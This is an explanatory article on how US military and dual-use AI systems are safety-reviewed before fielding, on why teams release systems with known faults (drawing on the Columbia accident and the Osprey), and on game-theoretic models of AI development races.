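# Safety review and release pressure in military and dual-use AI

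## Which reviews must a military AI system pass before it is used?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort surveillance images, recommend targets, steer drones and write code, and many of the models they use began as commercial products. A general-purpose model that drafts letters for an insurer can also summarize intelligence reports, so it is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. Such a system should go through safety review before it is released to its users (or fielded, if the system is military). Safety review here means any examination that must end in a decision before release, whether the examiners are test engineers, lawyers, weapons safety boards, network security officials or the company that trained the model.

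Reviews take time, and the people who decide on a release often face consequences for delay, such as a missed deadline, a lost contract or troops who lack a defence they asked for. Release pressure is the orders, deadlines and incentives that push them to release a system sooner. Officials under this pressure have lawful ways to move early. They can grant a waiver, which formally allows a team to skip a required review. They can accept a risk, which means that a named official releases the system despite a stated, unsolved problem. Or they can give interim approval, which permits use for a limited time or purpose while the review continues. Deferral means releasing a system with a known safety problem on the understanding that someone will deal with it later.

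The reviews' requirements determine what officials can waive or defer. This section starts with the American sequence of reviews because the United States was the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), from the Washington research institute CSIS.

### One tool and its reviewers

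Suppose a US Army programme office wants software that scans drone video for armoured vehicles. It licenses a commercial vision model, has a contractor train it further on military images, and plans two versions. In the analyst's version, the software draws a box around a vehicle and a soldier decides what to do. In the munition version, the same model runs on a small armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then attacks without human approval. This example is invented, but similar projects exist. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify battlefield targets automatically. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also uses the name Department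 of War) has more than 300 AI projects under way.

The company that trained the model examines it first. It picks the tests, decides what counts as a pass and can change either. The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, assigns duties to government offices but none to the model's developer. A buyer can write tests into the contract; otherwise it must rely on what the company reports. The company may well have measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, which is weak evidence that the model can recognize a tank under a camouflage net at dusk. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, said in a report on military testing that technical measures of a module's or system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

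The next step is developmental testing, in which the programme's engineers check whether the system meets its design requirements. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees and evaluates their work on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Under the directive, the engineers must test hardware and software, analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", repeatedly probe the system for cyber weaknesses, and show that any AI in it is robust according to the design requirements. If those requirements are vague, the robustness test is weak. The engineers must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new data. More detailed advice is in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and in a companion volume on autonomous systems that the Department of Defense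 (2025) completed that September. A programme manager does not need a waiver to depart from either guidebook.

In operational testing, typical soldiers use the tool under realistic conditions, with decoys, jammed radios and tired analysts. The armed services run these tests, and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the director's office) oversees them for major programmes and any others on the office's oversight list. Congress created the post in 1983 because it did not trust the services to evaluate weapons they wanted to buy. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the director as the senior adviser to the Secretary of Defense on operational and live-fire testing.

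DOT&E's *Legislation* sets out the statutory basis for the post. The test also has a basis in statute. Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, until initial operational testing is complete. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces* summarizes the conditions on that testing. Contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests. Contractors who helped build the system generally may not advise on the tests without a written waiver that ensures impartiality, and the Inspector General reviews these waivers. Results based only on computer models, simulations or document analysis do not count.

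The munition version would face a similar rule in the U.S. Code, under which major munitions programmes cannot go beyond low-rate production until realistic lethality testing is complete. DOT&E approves the strategy, the test plans and the number of test articles for these live-fire tests, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*.

The operational-testing statute requires that testing be completed, but a bad result does not in itself stop production. DOT&E's director reports the results to the Secretary and Congress, and the Secretary decides whether to proceed. DOT&E can therefore insist on a proper test, but it cannot veto fielding.

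Because the munition carries explosives, a service's weapons safety board also reviews it for accidental hazards, such as a fuze that arms early, a battery fire, or a software fault that launches the weapon on the ground. The directive ties this work to Military Standard 882E, under which engineers list hazards, grade each by severity and probability, and reduce what they can. Safety reviews then routinely end with a named official accepting the remaining risk, with graver risks going to more senior officials. The directive also allows some risk of failure, since the lowest possible risk could always be reached by never firing. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives.

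Lawyers must then decide whether the weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't specify who must conduct the review or what form of evidence they must use, and it doesn't require the state to publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy imposes a similar duty. The heads of the military services must ensure that every intended acquisition or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon receives a legal review, with particular attention to the law of war. The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the lawyers on this project would need to know how often the model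 mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and in what terrain. They can learn this only from testing, so inadequate testing also weakens the legal review.

Finally, both versions need an authorization to operate, the security approval that a US government information system requires before anyone connects and uses it. A designated official reads an assessment of the system's security controls and decides whether the remaining cyber risk is acceptable. The official can attach conditions or an end date to the approval. The approval concerns intrusion and data loss, so it is not evidence that the model can recognize a tank.

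Few public figures show how long these reviews take, and the best ones concern counter-drone weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on these weapons on September 28, 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The official release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer ran as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, gives the aim of cutting the time for tested systems to get authorization to operate "from months to days or weeks", so months had been normal. The release also sets a general target of 10 days for legal reviews, starting when the lawyers have the information they need. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

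### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Up to this point, the two versions of the tool have had much the same reviewers, but Directive 3000.09 treats them differently. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a revised version in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days. The description below is based on the 2023 text.

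The Department of Defense counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and could stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has chosen. It may find, track and prioritize targets, choose when to fire and home in by itself, as long as a person decides what to attack. Machine learning appears in neither definition, and CSIS pointed out that ordinary software is enough to make a weapon autonomous. For example, the Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone, loiters for up to nine hours, matches radar emissions against a stored library and dives on the source without a person approving the attack.

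On these definitions, the munition version is autonomous, and the analyst's version, if it forms part of a weapon at all, is semi-autonomous. A programme office could try to get the munition classed as semi-autonomous by having an operator pick "the tanks near the bridge" before launch. The glossary limits this by requiring a specific target group to be discrete, like a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of target or a particular model of tank does not qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) offers a harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator selected the group, but it no longer exists as such, and the directive does not settle whether the swarm may now find and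 attack the tanks one by one.

Intention matters too, because the same hardware can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the defence company Anduril. They can recognize and track targets and coordinate as a swarm, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Such a weapon is semi-autonomous because of how it is designed and operated, and both can change in the field. To guard against this, the directive bars regional and functional commanders from using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it out of its exempt category without specific approval.

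### The flowchart and the exemptions

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapons.

For everything else there is a one-page flowchart, which decides whether the weapon needs senior review, the extra approval by top officials that comes on top of all the reviews above. The programme checks first whether an earlier senior approval already covers the system, or whether its only intended use is semi-autonomous. If either is true, the weapon proceeds under ordinary acquisition rules. The same goes for a weapon that fits one of these descriptions:

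- an operator-supervised system that defends installations or crewed platforms, by attacking materiel, against sudden or saturating attacks
- an operator-supervised system that defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by attacking materiel
- a system that applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as a jammer

A system that fits none of these descriptions goes to senior review, and if the reviewers refuse approval, the service may not develop or field it. The munition in the example needs this review because it is used offensively to find and attack tanks, which none of the descriptions cover.

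The 2023 revision widened the exemptions from senior approval to cover the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". A robot carrying supplies in enemy territory could have an autonomous cannon to protect itself, and if it met a tank formation it could fight without senior approval, as long as it aimed at equipment. The article pointed out that enemy tanks usually have people in them. The revision also extended the exemption for installations to networked defences where the weapon and the site it protects are in different places. A decent argument for this extension is that a missile salvo leaves no time for human choices, and if a base's defences have to wait for a remote operator on a jammed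 link, people there may die.

Programme offices largely decide for themselves whether their weapons need senior review. They must document why an exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding. A standing working group will advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or agency requests it. An office with a deadline has an obvious incentive to interpret an exemption as covering its weapon. Officials also misread the policy as stricter than it is, which holds back defensive systems without making them safer. CSIS cites the Army colonel in charge of counter-drone requirements, who said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle. The policy had no such requirement, and it expressly exempted his class of weapon from senior review.

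### Two senior reviews and a waiver

A weapon that requires senior review must pass it twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials must approve the weapon each time. For a major programme, formal development starts at the decision point that the Pentagon calls Milestone B. Fielding means operational use, as distinct from tests, exercises and experiments.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
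|---|---|---|
| Approvers | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over force | A demonstration that interfaces, doctrine and training let them do so |
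| Control of an attack | A design that keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or consults the operator | Interfaces that trained operators understand, with clear steps to switch functions on and off |
| Testing | Plans for tests under realistic conditions | Assessed performance under realistic conditions; proof that developers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
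| Safety and security | A design that minimizes the probability and consequences of failure | Protections in place, and a monitoring regime for changes in environment, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The directive sets no deadline for either review and fixes no error rate or number of trials. Its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), no single level fits every context. The primer also stresses that the phrase does not require manual control of the weapon, but does require a person to decide how, when, where and why to use it. The standard therefore leaves the three officials wide discretion, and the value of the review lies mostly in the evidence a programme must assemble and the seniority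 of the people who sign.

Any of the four officials in the table may request a waiver from the Deputy Secretary of Defense "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit on waivers. The waiver clause covers only the section on senior review and the paragraph that imposes it. The duties to test and to hold a legal review are in two other sections, so on the plain text they still apply under a waiver, but the senior officials no longer check that they have been met. Safety then depends on the lower-level reviews, because nobody outside the service has to confirm that the tests were adequate unless DOT&E oversees the programme. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, since it is an internal order.

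Congress has responded with reporting requirements. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. The act for fiscal 2025 added an annual report. As DefenseScoop (2024) described it before the act passed, the report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those with a waiver and those under review. The act for fiscal 2026, whose text the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, requires that lawmakers be notified of each waiver, including its rationale, the weapon it covers and its expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The same act requires the annual report to list waivers of legal reviews as well, which suggests that lawmakers thought the legal review could be waived.

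### What is known of its use

The senior review went unused for at least its first six years. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson stated that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or any that did had received a waiver. Another possible explanation is that programmes classify their own weapons, and one that calls its weapon semi-autonomous never has to consider whether the review applies. CSIS took a more favourable view in 2022, citing the fact that no Pentagon organization had even tried to clear the review as proof of its rigour. But the lack of use doesn't show whether the review deters bad proposals, deters good ones or catches nothing.

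After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon stopped answering questions about these reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, and gave no reason for the change from 2019. At a conference that August, a senior official indicated that the process had started, that details were classified, and that staff were putting the rigour of the new version into practice. The Congressional Research Service wrote in its March 2026 primer that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. This gives some reason to think the reviews have begun, but there is no public evidence of how many weapons have passed, failed or skipped them.

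### Models that change after approval

The sequence suits a missile because engineers freeze the design, testers fire a sample, and the factory then makes copies that all behave alike. The analyst's tool has no such production run. Once it works on one laptop, copying it to ten thousand more costs almost nothing, so a legal stop at low-rate production does little to limit its spread.

When the enemy changes its camouflage, the contractor retrains the model on new images, which in effect produces a different model. The directive requires any change made after initial operational testing to undergo appropriate testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Each new or revised operating state (such as searching, tracking or attacking) must also have additional testing, as DOT&E directs. A change in how the system can move between states, such as an update that lets the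 munition go from searching to attacking without a confirmation step, may require a new operational test of the whole system.

This scheme works well for software whose designers wrote down its states. Retraining a neural network can change its behavior in every state without adding a new state, and detecting that change takes broad, expensive tests. The scheme also depends heavily on DOT&E to direct the retests, and the Pentagon cut that office's staff sharply in 2025.

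CSIS raised the question of whether retraining should trigger a new senior review under the 2012 text. Requiring a full review for every update would make an already difficult approval process insurmountable. It could also make the weapon less safe, since a model that nobody retrains gets worse as the battlefield changes. CSIS proposed that senior officials approve the retraining process, including its data and tests, and specify in advance which new features would require another review, much as car regulators treat software updates. The 2023 revision is looser. It requires new approval for a modified weapon only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The programme office makes the first judgment about what counts as "substantially", and nobody has published a measure for it.

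A model that did well in a desert trial may also do badly in a wet forest, even if its software has not changed. The remedy is to monitor systems after release, which the directive requires for weapons. For other AI projects, the Pentagon relies on a 2021 memo of six "responsible AI" tenets, which the director of the GAO review called a signal of what the department should implement and "not a department instruction". KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The second figure is ambiguous, because reviews are meant to find risks and the figure does not include how many the teams had fixed. The sample is also small, at ten projects out of more than 300, some of them at an early stage, but it shows that monitoring can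 still be unsettled well into a project.

Documentation helps with some of this by letting a reviewer find out which model was used to generate or test the code. Rules that took effect in September 2026 require Pentagon software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use for that work, and to have a person approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

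### The tool that nobody calls a weapon

Suppose the analyst's version was never part of a weapons programme. A headquarters buys licences for a commercial assistant to summarize reports. Staff find that it is good at comparing sightings, and within a few months a targeting cell is using it to rank what to strike next. The assistant needed an authorization to operate. But nobody ever proposed a weapon, so it was not reviewed under Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapon systems, and did not go before the weapons safety board or through the legal review of weapons.

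The Pentagon says people still make the decisions. In June 2026 an official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If commanders do weigh each recommendation, reviewing every database and map display as though it were a missile would be odd and would overwhelm the reviewers. But the same article describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April without announcement, that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If practice moves toward that, the human decision becomes a weaker substitute for reviewing the software.

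In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how an updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", as well as by weapons themselves. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) goes further and argues for treating the software chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. The difficulty is deciding which software to include. Just Security notes that software agents that gather data, plan and propose courses of action fit none of the directive's categories well. An agent that books transport for ammunition also contributes to a strike. A workable boundary would probably have to depend on how the software is used (whether its output nominates a target) and not on the product's name, which means that someone has to notice when the use changes.

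Operational testers are responsible for more systems than the directive covers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures for testing AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous ones, and its parent instruction, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers the department's systems and services in general. Both could apply to a targeting assistant. But a tool acquired through an office software contract has no programme manager with a test plan, and the testers may never learn of it.

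### Faster routes to the field

Acquisition law also offers faster routes than the standard one for major weapons. The urgent-need route is for commanders facing an immediate threat and aims to field a system within two years. The middle tier, which Congress created in the defence act for fiscal 2016, is for prototypes and mature technology that can reach users within five years. Both routes remove most of the paperwork the services use to agree on requirements, and programmes on both fit their testing to the schedule.

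The main safeguard a middle-tier project loses is the statutory ban on leaving low-rate production before operational testing is complete. The ban applies to major defence acquisition programmes, and a middle-tier project does not ordinarily count as one, however much it costs. Its operational testing then depends on Pentagon policy, which a Secretary can change without new legislation.

That policy is strict as written. The Department of Defense applied the directive's testing requirements "regardless of the acquisition pathway", included middle-tier projects and prototypes in its definition of fielding, and required programmes on every route to document an exemption from senior review. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* likewise extends the 2024 testing instruction to systems that come through "non-standard acquisition plans". A munition on a fast route must therefore undergo the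 same reviews as one on the slow route, but the reviews cover less. The directive requires "appropriate" and "realistic" testing without specifying how much, so a programme with 18 months can comply while running fewer trials, in fewer kinds of terrain, against a less inventive opponent.

Experiments face even less review. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told reporters in 2023 that it does not cover the science and technology phase (laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments). Breaking Defense noted that the most advanced autonomous programmes were all in that phase at the time. The exclusion makes sense because engineers have to try things before there is anything to review, but it also gives developers an incentive to keep a programme in that phase for as long as they can.

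On September 30, 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a plan for an autonomous warfare command, and told its staff to prototype another acquisition process, one that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment together. Testers who work beside operators can find faults sooner and get them fixed in days. But they would also answer to the commander who wants the weapon, the arrangement Congress distrusted in 1983.

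## Why do teams release systems with known safety problems?

Waivers, risk acceptances and interim approvals make it lawful to release a system with a known fault. Teams' incentives to do so are mostly ordinary. Military AI programmes rarely publish detailed records of their decisions, so these incentives are easiest to see in the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry 16 days later, and its seven astronauts died. NASA had known since the early 1980s that the tank shed foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) printed emails, slides and meeting records in its August 2003 report, so outsiders can follow the decisions almost day by day.

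### Fixed dates and uncertain accidents

In 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA had to persuade the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. It set February 19, 2004, as the launch date for Node 2, a section of the station. The date was realistic when managers approved it. Repairs and other delays then used up the spare time, leaving ten flights to prepare and launch in less than 16 months, but NASA kept the date. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it. Managers made up time by cutting some tests, doing tasks in parallel and scheduling work over the holidays. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce said there was, and the board agreed with the workforce.

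A deadline set outside the team is dangerous because the team can cut tests but can't move the deadline. In the invented Army project from the previous section, a vision model finds armoured vehicles for an analyst or an armed drone. Suppose the Army has promised Congress a demonstration in March, and in February the model starts to mistake buses for troop carriers when it rains. The team can't postpone the demonstration, so it drops the trials in rain.

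Delay is also much easier to see than danger. The shuttle and station managers briefed the head of NASA every month, and more than half of their slides typically covered the days of margin left before Node 2. In a 1990 study that CAIB describes, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that each mission had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the shuttle because its heat tiles failed, with debris accounting for about 40% of that risk. (Columbia's fatal damage was to the leading edge of the wing, which is not tiled.) On that estimate, a manager who launched on time ten times in a row had a 99% chance of never seeing such a loss, but one who delayed a launch would certainly have to explain it at the next briefing. If a shuttle was lost, the blame would be spread over twenty years of decisions in several offices.

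### The burden of proof

A programme normally has to show that a vehicle is safe to fly, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), engineers found during Columbia's last flight that they had to prove it was unsafe. They had film of foam hitting the wing but couldn't see the damage, so they wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit. Staff at NASA and one of its contractors made three separate requests for pictures. Managers did not pursue them because nobody had established that there was a safety problem, although the pictures were the best way to establish whether there was one.

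This reversal of the burden of proof happens easily with AI because nobody can test a model on every scene it will meet. A tester who reports that the model marked four buses as troop carriers will hear that four images prove nothing. They may not, but a thousand correct results in sunshine don't prove that the model is safe in rain either. A team in a hurry collects less evidence, and when there is little evidence, whoever has the burden of proof loses the argument.

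### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen. When people see an anomaly and nothing terrible follows, the next one looks to them like part of how the system works.

The shuttle's designers had required that the tank shed no debris. After the first flight in 1981, technicians replaced 300 tiles. By 1992 a hazard report listed foam loss as an "accepted risk", and in 1993 NASA described new strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience. In October 2002 a booster rocket was hit by foam from the same part of the tank that later shed the foam that destroyed Columbia. Managers had logged every earlier loss they knew of from that spot as an in-flight anomaly, which had to be resolved. This time they assigned an "action" due after the next launch, then let the deadline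 slip until after Columbia's launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) concluded that managers had confused accepting a risk with deciding that it was not a safety issue. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman had criticized the same reasoning about eroded seals.

This reasoning is sometimes sound. Engineers should learn from experience, and a fault that has recurred harmlessly ten thousand times probably deserves less attention than a new one. But the reasoning is less reliable when nobody can explain the anomaly and there have been few trials. After a hundred flights without a loss, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

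An analyst's tool could create false confidence in the model behind it. If the tool mistakenly draws a box around a bus every week or so and the soldier at the screen always catches the error, the staff may stop reporting it. The record would then show a year without an accident, and the programme office could cite it to justify putting the model on an armed drone, where no soldier checks the boxes.

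### Accepted risks and lost details

When a named person accepts a risk without setting a date for the repair, the risk can remain for most of an aircraft's life, even though being named ought to make people careful. Three US services use the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found that the programme had not fully responded to 34 known risks of failure in the airframe and engines. Of the 28 rated serious or medium, half had been open for about nine years or more. Four fatal Osprey accidents since 2022 have killed 20 service members, though the time these risks have been open doesn't show that any of them caused a particular crash.

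Known safety risks in military aircraft often go unresolved for years, and the Osprey is an extreme case. Newsday reports that a Navy review found the Osprey's catastrophic risks had gone unresolved for more than ten years on average, compared with six for the Navy's other aircraft. The repairs were expensive, and services with fleets of different sizes had to agree on them. GAO also found that the Pentagon had not settled who was responsible for making sure known risks were dealt with. Under those conditions, a repair competes for money every year with the programme's other needs, and the person who formally accepted the risk has probably changed jobs.

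Officials can only accept a risk that they have heard about properly, and warnings lose detail on the way up. A software tool called Crater predicted that foam could have penetrated the coating on the space shuttle Columbia's wing edge if it struck at more than 15 degrees. Engineers argued that the threshold should be 21 degrees because foam was light. They also discounted the tool's prediction for the tiles, arguing that it usually overestimated damage, although it had not been designed for such large debris. Eight days after launch, managers heard the conclusion that there was no "safety-of-flight" issue, with little discussion of the assumptions behind it. Engineers elsewhere in NASA were simulating a landing with damaged landing gear, but their concerns never reached the managers. Some engineers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) that they had feared ridicule if they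 spoke up. The board put much of the blame on the managers for failing to ask about the uncertainties or make it easy to raise them.

Safety problems can drop out of reports without anyone lying, because each layer of management needs a shorter report than the layer below it. For example, "94% accurate" may be a true summary of a vision model's test results even if the model scored 60% in rain.

### When is waiting worth it?

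The decision can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability of a serious failure if the team releases now, and *q* the probability if it waits and works on the fault. *H* is the harm from a failure and *D* is the value lost by the delay. Waiting is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *D*

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the armed drone has a 10% chance of a serious failure in its first year if the Army fields it now, and three months of retraining would cut this to 2%. A failure does 500 units of harm, where the units cover deaths, money and political damage on one scale. The three-month delay does 20 units of harm. Waiting avoids 0.08 × 500 = 40 units of expected harm, which is more than the 20 it causes, so the Army should wait.

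If a programme manager makes the decision, she bears the full loss from the delay, because it is her deadline, but only a quarter of the harm, most of which falls on the people in the bus. Her expected loss is 0.08 × 125 = 10 units if she releases the weapon and 20 if she waits, so she releases it, although nothing about the weapon has changed. She would prefer to wait only if she bore more than half of the harm. The ratio of the two shares distorts her decision. If she bore a quarter of both the harm and the loss from delay, she would choose correctly. An organization can therefore correct her incentives by increasing what she loses from an accident or reducing what she loses from a delay. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, see the same imbalance between countries, where new technologies often bring private benefits and widely spread risks.

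The answer changes again if failure is reversible. In the analyst's version, a wrong box misleads a soldier for an afternoon, and the office can restore the old model the next morning. If that cuts the harm to 50 units, waiting gains only 4 units and loses 20, so the Army should release the tool and fix it in use. This works only if someone is watching for errors and has the power to withdraw the model, and some officials in the GAO survey could not confirm that their own projects met those conditions.

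Delay can also kill people, as it did when armoured vehicles reached US troops in Iraq late. Suppose the model guides an interceptor for a base under drone attack, and the base loses two soldiers a month without it. A serious failure would kill 40 people. Three months of work on the fault would save 0.08 × 40 = 3.2 lives in expectation, but six soldiers would die during the delay, so the Army should release now. If the repair took one month, two soldiers would die during the delay, and the Army should wait. The break-even point is 1.6 months, so in a case like this, whether it is right to hold a review can depend on how long it takes.

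If a file spends three months in a queue and nobody tests or repairs anything, *q* equals *p* in the inequality and the whole delay is a loss. This is the best argument for cutting review times, but it supports hiring more reviewers as much as it supports cutting the review itself. Teams also rarely have to choose between full release and full delay. An interim approval for use in clear weather could capture most of the benefit while the team works on the system's performance in rain.

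In practice, people will argue mostly about *p*, because it has to be estimated from tests that the team may not have run. When a system repeatedly avoids accidents by luck, everyone's estimate of *p* falls even though *p* has not.

### Racing to the precipice

So far *D* has been fixed, but in a race it depends on what a rival does. Many later studies build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

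In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability matters much more for winning than skimping on safety does.

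Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to an equally careful rival. The price is a disaster risk that is higher by *ε* in the cases where the team wins, which is one time in *n*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium no team can gain by changing its own choice, so the gain and the cost balance, which gives

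*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose full safety.

Information has a stranger effect. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

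| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety if it is weak. When everyone knows everything, the leading team can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity *e*, which is almost none in a close race. The last row shows that full openness is still safer than private knowledge when enmity and *μ* are both low. Extra teams always add danger when teams know nothing or everything. But if each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, more teams can make the race safer, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that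 took risks.

This account fits a contest for a single system that would dominate all others, but it fits the vision model badly. Two armies can both field a vision model, coming second is a setback rather than a total defeat, and a failure kills the people nearby while the rival is unharmed. The account also assumes that safety always reduces performance, yet a munition that attacks buses is a poor weapon as well as a dangerous one. Applying the percentages above to ordinary military software would greatly exaggerate the danger.

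### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead matters. At a decisiveness of 1, a state with a net performance lead of half a point wins 62% of the time, and at 10 it wins 99% of the time. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Adding luck also changes how information affects risk. Public knowledge of capabilities becomes less risky than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. States that discover a wide gap compete less hard, which outweighs the added danger when states discover they are close and drop their precautions. Most military software probably belongs at the less decisive end, where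 public knowledge reduces risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge over time. In each period, a state can release the most powerful version of a weapon it can build, release a weaker and safer one, or wait. In an example with low enmity, both states always released their most powerful version if its chance of disaster was under about 17%, but held it back until they had mastered it if the chance was above about 20%. Partial safety improvements can therefore raise the total risk by making a weapon just safe enough to use. When enmity is high, a state that is behind but could still win by taking a risk can be more dangerous than one that has drawn level. When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too weak to win, a close race is riskier.

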